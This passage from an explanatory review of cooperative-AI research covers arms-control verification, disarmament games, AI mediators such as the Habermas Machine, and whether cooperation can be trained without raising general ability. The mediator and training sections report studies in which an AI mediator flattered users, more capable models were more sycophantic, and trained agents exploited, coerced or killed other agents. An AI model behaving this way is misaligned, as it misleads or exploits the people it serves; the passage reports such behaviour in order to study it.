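Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the film turns an even grey when 1,000 particles have hit each spot, and that the warhead lets 300 through at one spot. The owner puts 700 there in advance. A genuine warhead brings the count to about 1,000 at every spot, whatever its design, so the inspectors learn very little from the film. A fake that lets 400 through would bring this spot to 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 either way, so the difference would stand out.

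The owner could cheat by preparing one film to match the fake, but this works only if the inspectors put that film behind the fake. The owner therefore has at most an even chance of passing one round, and less than one chance in a thousand of passing all ten if the test is repeated ten times.

The method shows only that two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass too. Its development has been slow. Sandia National Laboratories reported on a tabletop exercise in 2015, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) moved the idea from theory to a physical apparatus. *ZKPs* describes work at Princeton's plasma physics laboratory that used test objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses the related problem of tracking warheads without revealing their sensitive details. It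 offers a software prototype and a simulation, and leaves agreements among more than two states to future work.

### Giving up options in steps

Proof that a state has given up a weapon is useful only if giving it up is in the state's interest. Dafoe and colleagues cite *Disarmament Games*, a 2017 paper by Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer, as an example of how commitments can raise welfare. In a disarmament game, players take turns ruling out some of their own options, then play with those that remain.

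The example below is an invented one. Two states each choose to trade with the other, guard their border or raid.

| | Column trades | Column guards | Column raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row trades** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **Row guards** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Row raids** | 8, 0 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and each get 2. Row cannot fix this by binding itself to trade, because Column would then raid and get 8.

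Row can instead give up raiding but keep the option of guarding. If Column goes on raiding, Row guards and Column gets 3. If Column gives up raiding too, both states do best by trading and get 6 each, so Column has a good reason to follow. If Column doesn't follow, Row loses only 1 point by going first. Neither state ends up guarding, but if Row had given up guarding at the start, Column would have preferred to raid.

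In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, players have only two options, with no intermediate step between them. Deng and Conitzer also let players rule out mixed strategies, for example by promising never to defect with a probability above 90 percent, and proved that players can then reach all desirable payoffs. If players can only give up whole actions, deciding whether they can reach a particular outcome is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

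According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an advantage of such commitments is that others can check afterwards whether the player took the forbidden action. But a check after a raid comes too late to stop it. Suppose Column secretly keeps the option to raid, and Row finds out in time with probability *q*. Column then gets 3 if Row finds out in time and 8 if not, which averages 8 − 5*q*. This is more than the 6 that Column gets by being honest, unless *q* is at least 40 percent.

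### When inspections help an attacker

Row could raise *q* by sending more inspectors, but the inspectors would see more than whether Column still has the means to raid. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

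Suppose that inspectors in the example also learn where Column's defences are weak, and that attacking with weapons the deal doesn't cover would be worth 12*q* to Row. Keeping the deal is worth 6, so Row has no reason to attack as long as *q* is at most 50 percent. A deal is therefore possible when *q* is between 40 and 50 percent. If inspections reveal twice as much, so that the attack is worth 24*q*, the upper limit falls to 25 percent, which is below the 40 percent minimum, and no level of monitoring works. In Coe and Vaynman's model, which has the same structure, a deal is always possible without the trade-off, however tempting it is to cheat.

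Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed its people in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. The same inference makes silence look bad when claims can be checked, but here it was wrong. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off between transparency and security, which is a strong claim about a war with several proposed causes.

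Arms control agreements have been easier where states could watch each other without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build in open yards where spies can count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also refused inspections that would have shown how poorly prepared it was. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded later because by then states could count each other's missiles by satellite.

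Satellites, often the first example people give of a technology that made arms control possible, were neither neglected nor single-purpose. Governments built them to spy and would have done so without any treaty, and a picture good enough to count missile silos can also be used to target them.

A better model for funders is the sensor that American negotiators devised for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States had first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The sensor instead checked missiles leaving a single factory. It showed whether each one was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Some cheating would have gone undetected, but the risk was low enough for both sides to sign.

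The trade-off does not explain everything. Earlier scholars put more blame on domestic politics, although Coe and Vaynman answer that politicians fight over arms control largely because adequate monitoring is so hard to agree on. In the test ban talks of 1977 to 1980, the parties had agreed on inspection arrangements, so something else must have kept them from a treaty.

Much of this system has since disappeared. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, stopped in 2020 and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards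 limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two are each believed to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

### What carries over to AI

The data centres that train the largest AI models are big, take a long time to build and use a lot of electricity, so a rival can find them without permission, as it can warships. But the same chips can run a customer-service agent or a weapons programme, which makes data centres more like the aircraft factories that negotiators failed to limit. Coe and Vaynman expected states to find cyber weapons harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are not large physical objects and look much like civilian software.

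A rule about what a data centre may do needs some form of inspection, and the trade-off between verification and secrecy may be severe. An inspector who can see what the chips are running may also be able to see the model, which is among the most valuable things a rival could steal. Tools that reveal only a single fact, such as hardware attestation or cryptographic proofs, could serve the same purpose as sensors at factory gates in arms control. Attestation would be the weaker of the two, since the government under suspicion would own the machines.

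Zero-knowledge comparison suits a rule that says "run only this approved model", because inspectors can compare the model in use with a reference copy. It doesn't help with a rule that says "run only safe models", since a match shows only that the two models are the same.

Step-by-step disarmament is harder to transfer to AI. Other states can watch a missile being destroyed, and replacing it takes time and factories, but a state that deletes a model may have kept a copy where inspectors won't find it. The method is more promising for things that are hard to copy, such as chips, which states could put into storage under joint guard a few at a time.

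The 1963 treaty also suggests that if governments limit only the activity they can see, it may move to where they can't see it. If an agreement covers only very large data centres, developers may spread their work over smaller ones, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Such an agreement could still be worth signing because it might slow the work down, but its negotiators should expect this response.

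One way to ease the trade-off is to have a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether each side is complying. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, suggests that countries other than the United States and China could verify agreements as neutral parties. The United States and China would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no foreign intelligence service had infiltrated them. Iraq had good reason to doubt this about the inspectors sent there.

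The call offers about 10 million dollars in total, and verification is only one of its subjects. By 1961, Vela Uniform was spending more than six times that amount each year, before adjusting for inflation, and it still came too late for the negotiations it was meant for. Governments that may want an AI agreement in the early 2030s therefore have reason to fund verification research now, even though it may go unused for years if they fail to agree.

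## Mediators and trusted intermediaries

Trusted intermediaries include neutral inspectors and mediators. In game theory, a mediator is a third party that makes a player's move for them if they ask it to. In ordinary speech, a mediator helps people in a dispute find an agreement, which they can accept or reject. Researchers have tried AI systems as both kinds of mediator.

### Delegating a move

In game theory, a mediator moves on behalf of players who authorize it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. It cannot force players to authorize it. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) looked for plans that remain stable even if groups of players withdraw together.

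In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple plan is enough. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. With the earlier payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

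Delegating never gives a player less than defecting does, and it gives them 3 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. If both delegate, neither gains by withdrawing. Game theorists call this a mediated equilibrium.

The mediator has to know who has delegated and must control their moves, because a player who could delegate and then defect anyway would get 5. Everyone must also trust it to follow the plan. It doesn't need to see what other players do, and it needs no money or power to punish. However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Column defects, Row gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

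A navigation app is a familiar example of a mediator, since drivers who follow it let it choose their routes. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, studied how the power of such mediators depends on the information they have.

### Will agents use a mediator?

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained selfish agents and a mediator together. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma without the mediator, the agents learned to defect more than 99 percent of the time. With the mediator, they delegated to it about 96 percent of the time. The mediator's reward was the combined payoff of the agents that delegated. It learned to cooperate 98 percent of the time when both agents delegated and about 1 percent of the time when only one did. This is nearly the plan in the table.

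This approach fails in larger groups. Suppose three players each have 1 point, which they can keep or put into a pot. The pot doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three, so each player gains 1 if everyone contributes. If the mediator contributes for its clients whenever it has at least two, two clients gain 1/3 each, while the third player gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining.

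The mediator can fix this by contributing less often when someone has not joined. If it contributes only 75 percent of the time when it has two clients, the outsider gains 1 on average, which is no better than joining. The two clients' average gain then drops from 1/3 to 1/4.

In the experiments, the simple mediator reached 65 percent of the best possible payoff with three players and almost nothing with 10 or 25. A mediator that also had to make joining worthwhile reached 89, 83 and 82 percent with 3, 10 and 25 players. When three players repeated the game and could withdraw after every round, this second mediator reached only 48 percent, but it reached 99 percent when each decision to delegate lasted ten rounds. However, longer delegation also makes it harder for players to leave a bad mediator.

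Language models can write such plans themselves. In *CoopEval*, the models proposed mediators and voted on them, as they did with contracts, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The average payoff was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. Contracts averaged 0.80, and mediation did worse mainly because weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with mediation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini models averaged more than 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

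In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde, who led the benchmark, suggests that mediation works fairly well because it reduces a hard strategic problem to the single choice of whether to delegate. Tewolde warns that choosing the mediator differently might produce different results.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people find common ground on political questions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in Britain with 5,734 participants. Each discussion had the following steps:

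1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
4. The participants rank these drafts and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to write new statements, and the participants rank those and compare the new winner with the old one.

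The participants never talk to each other, and each question takes about 15 minutes.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, a modest margin over the 50 percent that would mean no preference. The AI was also much faster, taking seconds where the humans took minutes. Tessler and colleagues also report that participants found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after mediation, but people who only read each other's opinions were not.

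The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election in the third step, not to the drafting.

### Weaker results

Later experiments with other systems were less encouraging. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied 879 people who decided in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. A language model facilitator did not significantly improve consensus. The results may differ because a written statement can include something for everyone, but a dollar given to one charity is not available to another.

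Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play the seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Talks broke down in 47 percent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI mediator's messages calmed the sellers, lowering their negative emotion score from 0.24 to 0.18, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the humans. When the two sides cared about different issues and so had more to trade, they seemed to gain more with the AI, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The human mediators were novices recruited online, so professionals might have done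 better.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI mediator with professional human mediators, but only in preparing one party before the talks. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two flatmates about chores, guests and quiet hours, then discussed it with either the AI or a human mediator. Both kinds of mediator increased trust and confidence, and the AI guessed the students' priorities more accurately than the humans did.

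But the AI flattered people, affirming what the student had said in about 37 percent of its messages, compared with 19 percent for the humans. Afterwards, students who had talked with the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked with a human rated them as less important. A mediator that flatters both sides could make them less willing to compromise. In a smaller experiment, new instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 17 percent, but trust no longer rose significantly. None of the students went on to negotiate, so it is unclear whether either version would have led to better agreements.

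### Benefit and neglect

Mediators do fairly well on asymmetric benefit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who declines to delegate can still get a payoff of 1 by defecting, just as it could without a mediator. A disputant can likewise ignore a human or AI mediator's suggestions. Declining a mediator's offer is much safer than refusing a threat, because the offer itself does no harm.

That safety depends on what the mediator may do to people who decline. Suppose only Row can punish, giving up 1 point to take 3 from Column, as in the earlier example. A mediator might plan to defect for Row and cooperate for Column if both delegate, but to defect and punish for Row if Column declines. Column then gets 0 by delegating and at most −2 by declining, so it delegates. Its choice is only formally voluntary, and it ends up with less than the 1 it got when nobody could punish and there was no mediator.

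*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that doesn't punish. Each player submits a move and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then chooses moves for those who agreed, maximizing their total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the original moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit "defect" and let the mediator change it, they get 3 each instead of 1. In simulations, some learning agents refused to delegate to a punishing mediator, and total payoffs were higher with the Pareto mediator.

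Some uses of AI mediators are more neglected than others. Companies have good reason to build AI for dispute resolution, which has paying customers and a shortage of mediators. Bergen and Kraus also cite a survey in which 34 percent of mediators skipped substantive preparation in civil cases and 61 percent did so in family cases.

Software for public deliberation has fewer buyers, although its benefits can be large. When the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys, patients, doctors and advocates helped design a widely praised system, but the process took 20 years. A faster process would have benefited thousands of patients, who would not have been the ones buying the software. The area has received some attention, including from Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine and published its data.

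The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* follows this reasoning. It seeks tools for high-stakes problems such as climate change and armed conflict rather than commercial products. The 2026 joint call, however, leaves out human mediation. The experiments so far offer little evidence about such high-stakes problems, because their participants stood to gain or lose at most small sums.

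### Who writes the plan

The person who writes a mediator's plan can decide who gets the gains. A plan that cooperates for Row only 40 percent of the time gives the same lopsided result as Row's earlier 40 percent promise, and Column still does better by delegating than by withdrawing. The operator can also take the gains itself by charging each player a fee of almost 2 points.

Bias can also arise unintentionally. The Habermas Machine depends on predicting which statements people will like, and language models may predict less accurately for people who don't write standard English. If so, even a fair count of the predicted votes would misrepresent those people's preferences. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that biased statements had shifted participants' beliefs and found none, but that doesn't rule out prediction errors in other groups.

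Auditable rules are a partial answer. Outsiders can check the Habermas Machine's voting rule, and its developers suggest showing participants the system's predictions so that they can correct them. For large groups, they propose working in stages. A thousand people could form 100 groups of ten. The system would combine the groups' 100 statements into ten and then into one, and participants could check the result at every stage. Tewolde proposes a standard document for each mechanism, recording its guarantees, test results and known failures.

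These checks take time and cover some parts of the process better than others. An auditor can confirm that the system counted the votes correctly but will find it harder to tell whether the drafts left out a reasonable compromise. Publishing the rules also helps people manipulate them. Asking people to rank the proposals reduces this problem, because exaggerating their dislike of a proposal can't push it below last place.

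### Keeping secrets

Mediators find good trades more easily when people tell them what they want. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the mediators could see how many points each side had given to each issue. But a mediator that passes private information to the other side can do great harm. In the earlier dispute over 100 points, a cautious Row offers everyone 40, but if it learns that Column is weak, it offers only 10.

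A mediator can also reveal a secret through its proposals. Suppose Column honestly tells the mediator whether it is tough or weak, and the mediator proposes an even split of what the two sides gain by not fighting. This split gives Column 55 if it is tough and 40 if it is weak. If the mediator proposes 40, Row can infer that Column is weak, reject the proposal and offer 10. A weak Column that expects this will tell the mediator it is tough.

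The parties could agree beforehand to accept whatever the mediator proposes, but then they lose the protection of being able to decline. Alternatively, the mediator could always propose 40, which reveals nothing but gives a tough Column no gain from settling.

### False consensus

A mediator that aims for agreement may propose a statement that everyone accepts because it settles nothing. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it, and one is undecided. The drafts are "lower it", "keep it" and "young people deserve a say in decisions that affect them". The four who have taken a side rank their own position first and the vague statement second, and the undecided person ranks the vague statement first. The vague statement then beats each of the others by three to two in head-to-head votes, though it doesn't say whether to lower the voting age.

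The Habermas Machine's statements were informative in small groups, but its developers warn that larger groups might get short, bland ones. Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

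One remedy is for the statement to list the group's disagreements as well as its agreements. Another, described in *Habermolt* (2026), is to choose several statements that represent the range of opinions in proportion to their support. Both reflect the group's views more accurately than a single vague statement, but they leave the group with more work before it can decide.

### One mediator or several

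If everyone depends on one provider, a breakdown or policy change can end cooperation everywhere at once. European organisations saw this risk in 2026, when they lost access to a frontier cybersecurity model. A provider may also have a stake in the dispute. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, OpenAI models played both the buyer and the AI mediator. This is harmless in a laboratory, but OpenAI would have a conflict of interest if the buyer were a real customer.

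Competition between mediators gives people alternatives and should reduce fees. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row and Column choose different mediators, each mediator has only one client and defects. If players choose at random among *k* equally good mediators, each expects 1 + 2/*k* points, which is 3 with one mediator, 2 with two and 1.4 with five. Mediators could avoid this loss by recognising each other's clients, but they would need a shared standard and a way to check that the other will honour its commitment. A stronger party may also insist on whichever mediator favours it.

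### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

Sometimes the parties can do without a trusted person or company. Secure multi-party computation is a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several people's secrets without showing the secrets to anyone. Suppose three people can contribute 4, 7 and 9 to a project and want to know only the total. Each splits their number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others:

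| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's 4** | 10 | −3 | −3 |
| **B's 7** | 2 | 8 | −3 |
| **C's 9** | −5 | 6 | 8 |
| **Sum announced** | 7 | 11 | 2 |

The three announced sums add up to 20, the correct total, and no one has seen another person's number.

The result itself can still reveal too much. Suppose a protocol sets a price halfway between the most a buyer will pay, 10, and the least a seller will accept, 6. The price is 8, so the buyer can work out the seller's limit. The protocol also doesn't stop people from lying. If the seller enters 8 instead of 6, the price rises to 9. If the buyer also enters 7 instead of 10, the protocol finds no deal, although both would have gained from one.

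Cryptography is also limited by the computation it requires, so for now it suits a mediator that applies a fixed rule better than one that reads arguments and drafts compromises. Sealed hardware could run a language model with less computation, but the machine's owner may be able to break into it.

Cryptography could also protect a cartel. Two shops could let the same pricing service set their prices under the plan in the first table, which sets high prices if both shops subscribe and a competitive price if only one does. Each shop would do best by subscribing, without talking to the other, and their customers would pay more. Competition among mediators wouldn't help the customers, because the shops would choose a service that kept prices high. A regulator could inspect the company running the service or shut it down, but if the shops used a cryptographic protocol instead, there would be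 no company to inspect and the protocol would hide the evidence.

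## Can cooperative capabilities be advanced without advancing general ability?

A mediator can help two agents cooperate without changing either of them. But a developer has to train skills such as discerning listening into the agent itself, and that training may also make the agent better at hard bargaining, making threats and everything else. If it always did, promoting cooperation would be another way of building more powerful systems, and differential development would fail.

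The strategy therefore depends on the claim that at least some interventions, such as training, a new instruction or a change in the rules, raise an agent's cooperative performance while leaving its general ability and its ability to coerce about the same. To test this claim, researchers have to measure all three abilities before and after the intervention. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for research on how far differential development is possible. It expects to fund studies of how cooperative capabilities arise only if those studies aim at general conclusions about cause and effect.

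Comparing different models' scores cannot show whether training can improve cooperation without also improving general ability. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on general ability and 60, 50 and 40 on cooperation, so the more capable models cooperate less. If training then raises every model's cooperation score by 10 and its general score by 5, the more capable models still cooperate less, even though the training improved both abilities. Conversely, larger models may do better on both tests even though a little extra training raises only cooperation.

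### Individual and collective ability

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a way to keep the two kinds of ability apart. In a delegation game, each person hands their decisions to an AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another. How well the people do depends mainly on four things:

- individual alignment, or how closely each agent's preferences match those of its own person;
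- individual capability, or how well each agent pursues its preferences, given what the others do;
- collective alignment, or how similar the agents' preferences are to one another;
- collective capability, or how much more the agents achieve together than selfish play would give them.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road.

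| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does. Two cars that choose perfectly for themselves therefore both take it and get 3 each, so they have full individual capability but no collective capability. They could instead toss a coin to decide who takes the beach road, with the loser keeping to the result even though switching to the motorway would gain it 1. Each would then get 4 on average, the highest possible. Collective capability would rise from 0 to 1, although neither car would have become any better at choosing a road for itself.

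A car that follows the coin toss does not show how well it would choose if it were acting selfishly, so Sourbut and colleagues estimate the two capabilities by observing agents both alone and together. They also prove that the four quantities are independent, meaning that any one can take any value while the other three stay the same. This removes the objection that cooperative ability is just general ability under another name, but it doesn't show whether any practical training method changes one without the other.

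The framework also doesn't distinguish cooperation from coercion. If the first car always takes the motorway and forces the second onto the beach road, the average payoff is still 4 and collective capability is still 1, although the second car gets 2 instead of 3. Researchers therefore have to measure coercive ability separately.

### What competition teaches

Dafoe and colleagues gave a reason to expect that training will raise both cooperative and coercive skill. Competition trains agents well because it provides a smooth, motivating curriculum that can grow indefinitely. A rival that improves alongside the learner keeps providing slightly harder problems, which nobody has to write. An agent that learns to hold a group together may also learn to penalise people. Dafoe and colleagues asked whether the two gains can be separated, but did not offer a way to do it.

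A recent experiment supports part of the worry. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games in which some players have hidden roles and the group argues about who they are. Reinforcement learning was particularly good at teaching models to infer roles and predict what others would do. A further version trained teammates together and rewarded them for reading other players and for influencing them. It played better still, and people rated its behaviour as more persuasive and more socially useful. The training rewarded influence directly, so the increase in persuasiveness was to be expected. But players in these games have to steer votes, so anyone who wants a good team player has a reason to reward influence.

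The training method matters too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning turned initially cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced models. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how the other player learns, earned higher joint payoffs in three two-player dilemmas and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. So training in a mixed-motive game need not produce an exploiter. However, accounting for how others learn is also the basis of opponent shaping, which can be used for extortion.

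### Does cooperation rise with general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a test for a similar problem in AI safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was, so that a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put them on a common scale.
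2. Find the single weighted combination of those scores that best accounts for the differences between models. This is the capabilities score, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. The result runs from −100 percent, for opposite rankings, to 100 percent, for identical ones.

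Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5 percent. ETHICS, a benchmark that asks models to recognise moral considerations, correlated with capabilities at 82.2 percent, so it is close to being another ability test. A benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back whatever answer the user prefers, correlated at −66.8 percent, so more capable models tended to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with ability and scores on tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

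Some cooperative capabilities seem to track general ability more closely than others. Theory-of-mind scores, for example, have tended to rise as models grow. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that 25 models had similar coordination scores, from 0.62 to 0.85, while their rates of cooperation differed 48-fold.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes closest to applying the test to cooperation. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds in a setting where helping carried no penalty. Across eight models, the rank correlation between performance and general ability was only 8 percent. Ren and colleagues also use rank correlation. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached 17 percent.

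Eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −70 to 75 percent, so it could be far above the 40 percent line. Another weakness is that ability was measured by Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking whose correlation with Ren and colleagues' capabilities score was only 62 percent.

Other evidence suggests that some gains in ability reduce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length contributed less in public goods games, where everyone benefits from a common pot but each player would rather let others pay. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation from research on people, who may have a first impulse to cooperate that reflection suppresses.

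If this holds for newer models, general progress will not produce cooperation by itself, which strengthens the case that the work is neglected. But it is weak evidence about whether cooperation can be improved separately from general ability. For example, the Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. Ren and colleagues found that it correlates with accuracy at 95.5 percent across language models, yet it can still isolate an improvement in calibration when researchers compare two techniques on the same model. A cooperation test could likewise track ability across models and still be useful for judging a particular training run.

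### Lessons from two contests

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest wanted to advance abilities that help cooperation more than general abilities do, "to the extent that this is possible". *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Each entry supplied agents for four simulated worlds, where they interacted with unfamiliar agents that the organisers had trained. In the final round, 23 teams were tested on 51 hidden scenarios, and eight beat the best existing method.

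The organisers ranked entries by the average reward of the team's own agents, which turned out to be a poor measure of cooperation because entries that scored well often left the strangers badly off. In one recording, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. In another world, some strangers would clean a polluted river if they saw someone else start. One entry's agents exploited this reciprocity by starting to clean, then going to eat apples while the strangers continued.

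The winning team's hand-written rules had agents begin one game with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam, and treat any neighbour that didn't do the same as an outsider. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare, including the effect on strangers, and rank entries in each world separately.

In their reanalysis, Tešić and colleagues linked top scores to situations that demanded no cooperation. They also found that some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. A developer who used the contest score to guide training could therefore have raised general ability and mistaken it for cooperation.

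The 2024 Concordia Contest dealt with part of this problem by requiring every team to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams submitted only the code around the model, such as memory, calculations and rules for handling information. Smith and colleagues chose this design partly so that nobody could win by using a stronger model. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline.

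Cooperative performance can therefore improve while the model stays the same, though the gains were modest. But better memory and arithmetic would also help an agent keep accounts or commit fraud, so the agent's general ability may have risen even though the model's did not. Persuasion, the ability that most distinguished the best agents, is also dual-use. Smith and colleagues found that agents lost track of their tasks or goals, often because of limits in the language model. Fixing those failures might require a more capable model, in which case improving cooperation would also mean advancing general ability.

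### Changing one model

Experiments that change a single model are better evidence than contests. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B on examples of cooperation and tested it before and after on two unrelated benchmarks. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the scores differed by one problem. On 164 programming problems, both versions solved 83, and each version solved 13 that the other missed.

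The trained agents also influenced unmodified ones. In a public goods game, unmodified agents contributed 58.5 on average when no trained agents took part and 73.4 when four did.

This is the clearest evidence that cooperative capabilities can be advanced without advancing general ability, but the matching scores make it look stronger than it is. With 26 answers changing, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten problems, or 6 percentage points, in either direction, so the programming test rules out only a fairly large change. Neither benchmark measures coercion.

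The training may also have changed the model's tendencies more than its abilities. Sourbut and colleagues would call this a change in the agents' preferences, and so in alignment. A model that cooperates more often isn't necessarily better at finding a deal with a difficult partner. *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows how easily the tendency to cooperate can shift without any training. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 percent when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both conditions, but this isn't evidence of skill, because an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit.

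To convince a funder who wants to support the skill itself, an experiment would have to train one model, then measure how it performs with unfamiliar and uncooperative partners, on a broad range of general tasks, and on a coercion test like the one in *Inter-Agent Influence*. The experimenters would also have to instruct the model to misuse what it had learned, since a friendly model may not use a coercive skill it has acquired.

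### Rules outside the model

Funders can avoid much of this difficulty by supporting contracts, registries and mediators instead of skills, and the 2026 joint call excludes capability work. *CoopEval* provides the best evidence for this approach. The models it tested mostly defected without outside mechanisms but earned far more under contracts, even though they were unchanged.

Rules are also easier to contain than skills. A model can use a skill in every task, whereas a contract system affects only those who use it, and its operator can inspect, restrict or shut it down. A funder can therefore limit how a contract system is used, but nobody can limit a skill in the same way once a developer has released the model's weights.

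The main objection is that more capable agents make better use of the same rules. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish agents without contracts get 1 each, however well they negotiate. With contracts, a skilled negotiator may get 4.2 and leave a poor one with 1.2. Contracts do not make either agent more capable, but they raise the value of negotiating skill from 0 to 3 points, which gives users a reason to want more capable agents and companies a reason to build them.

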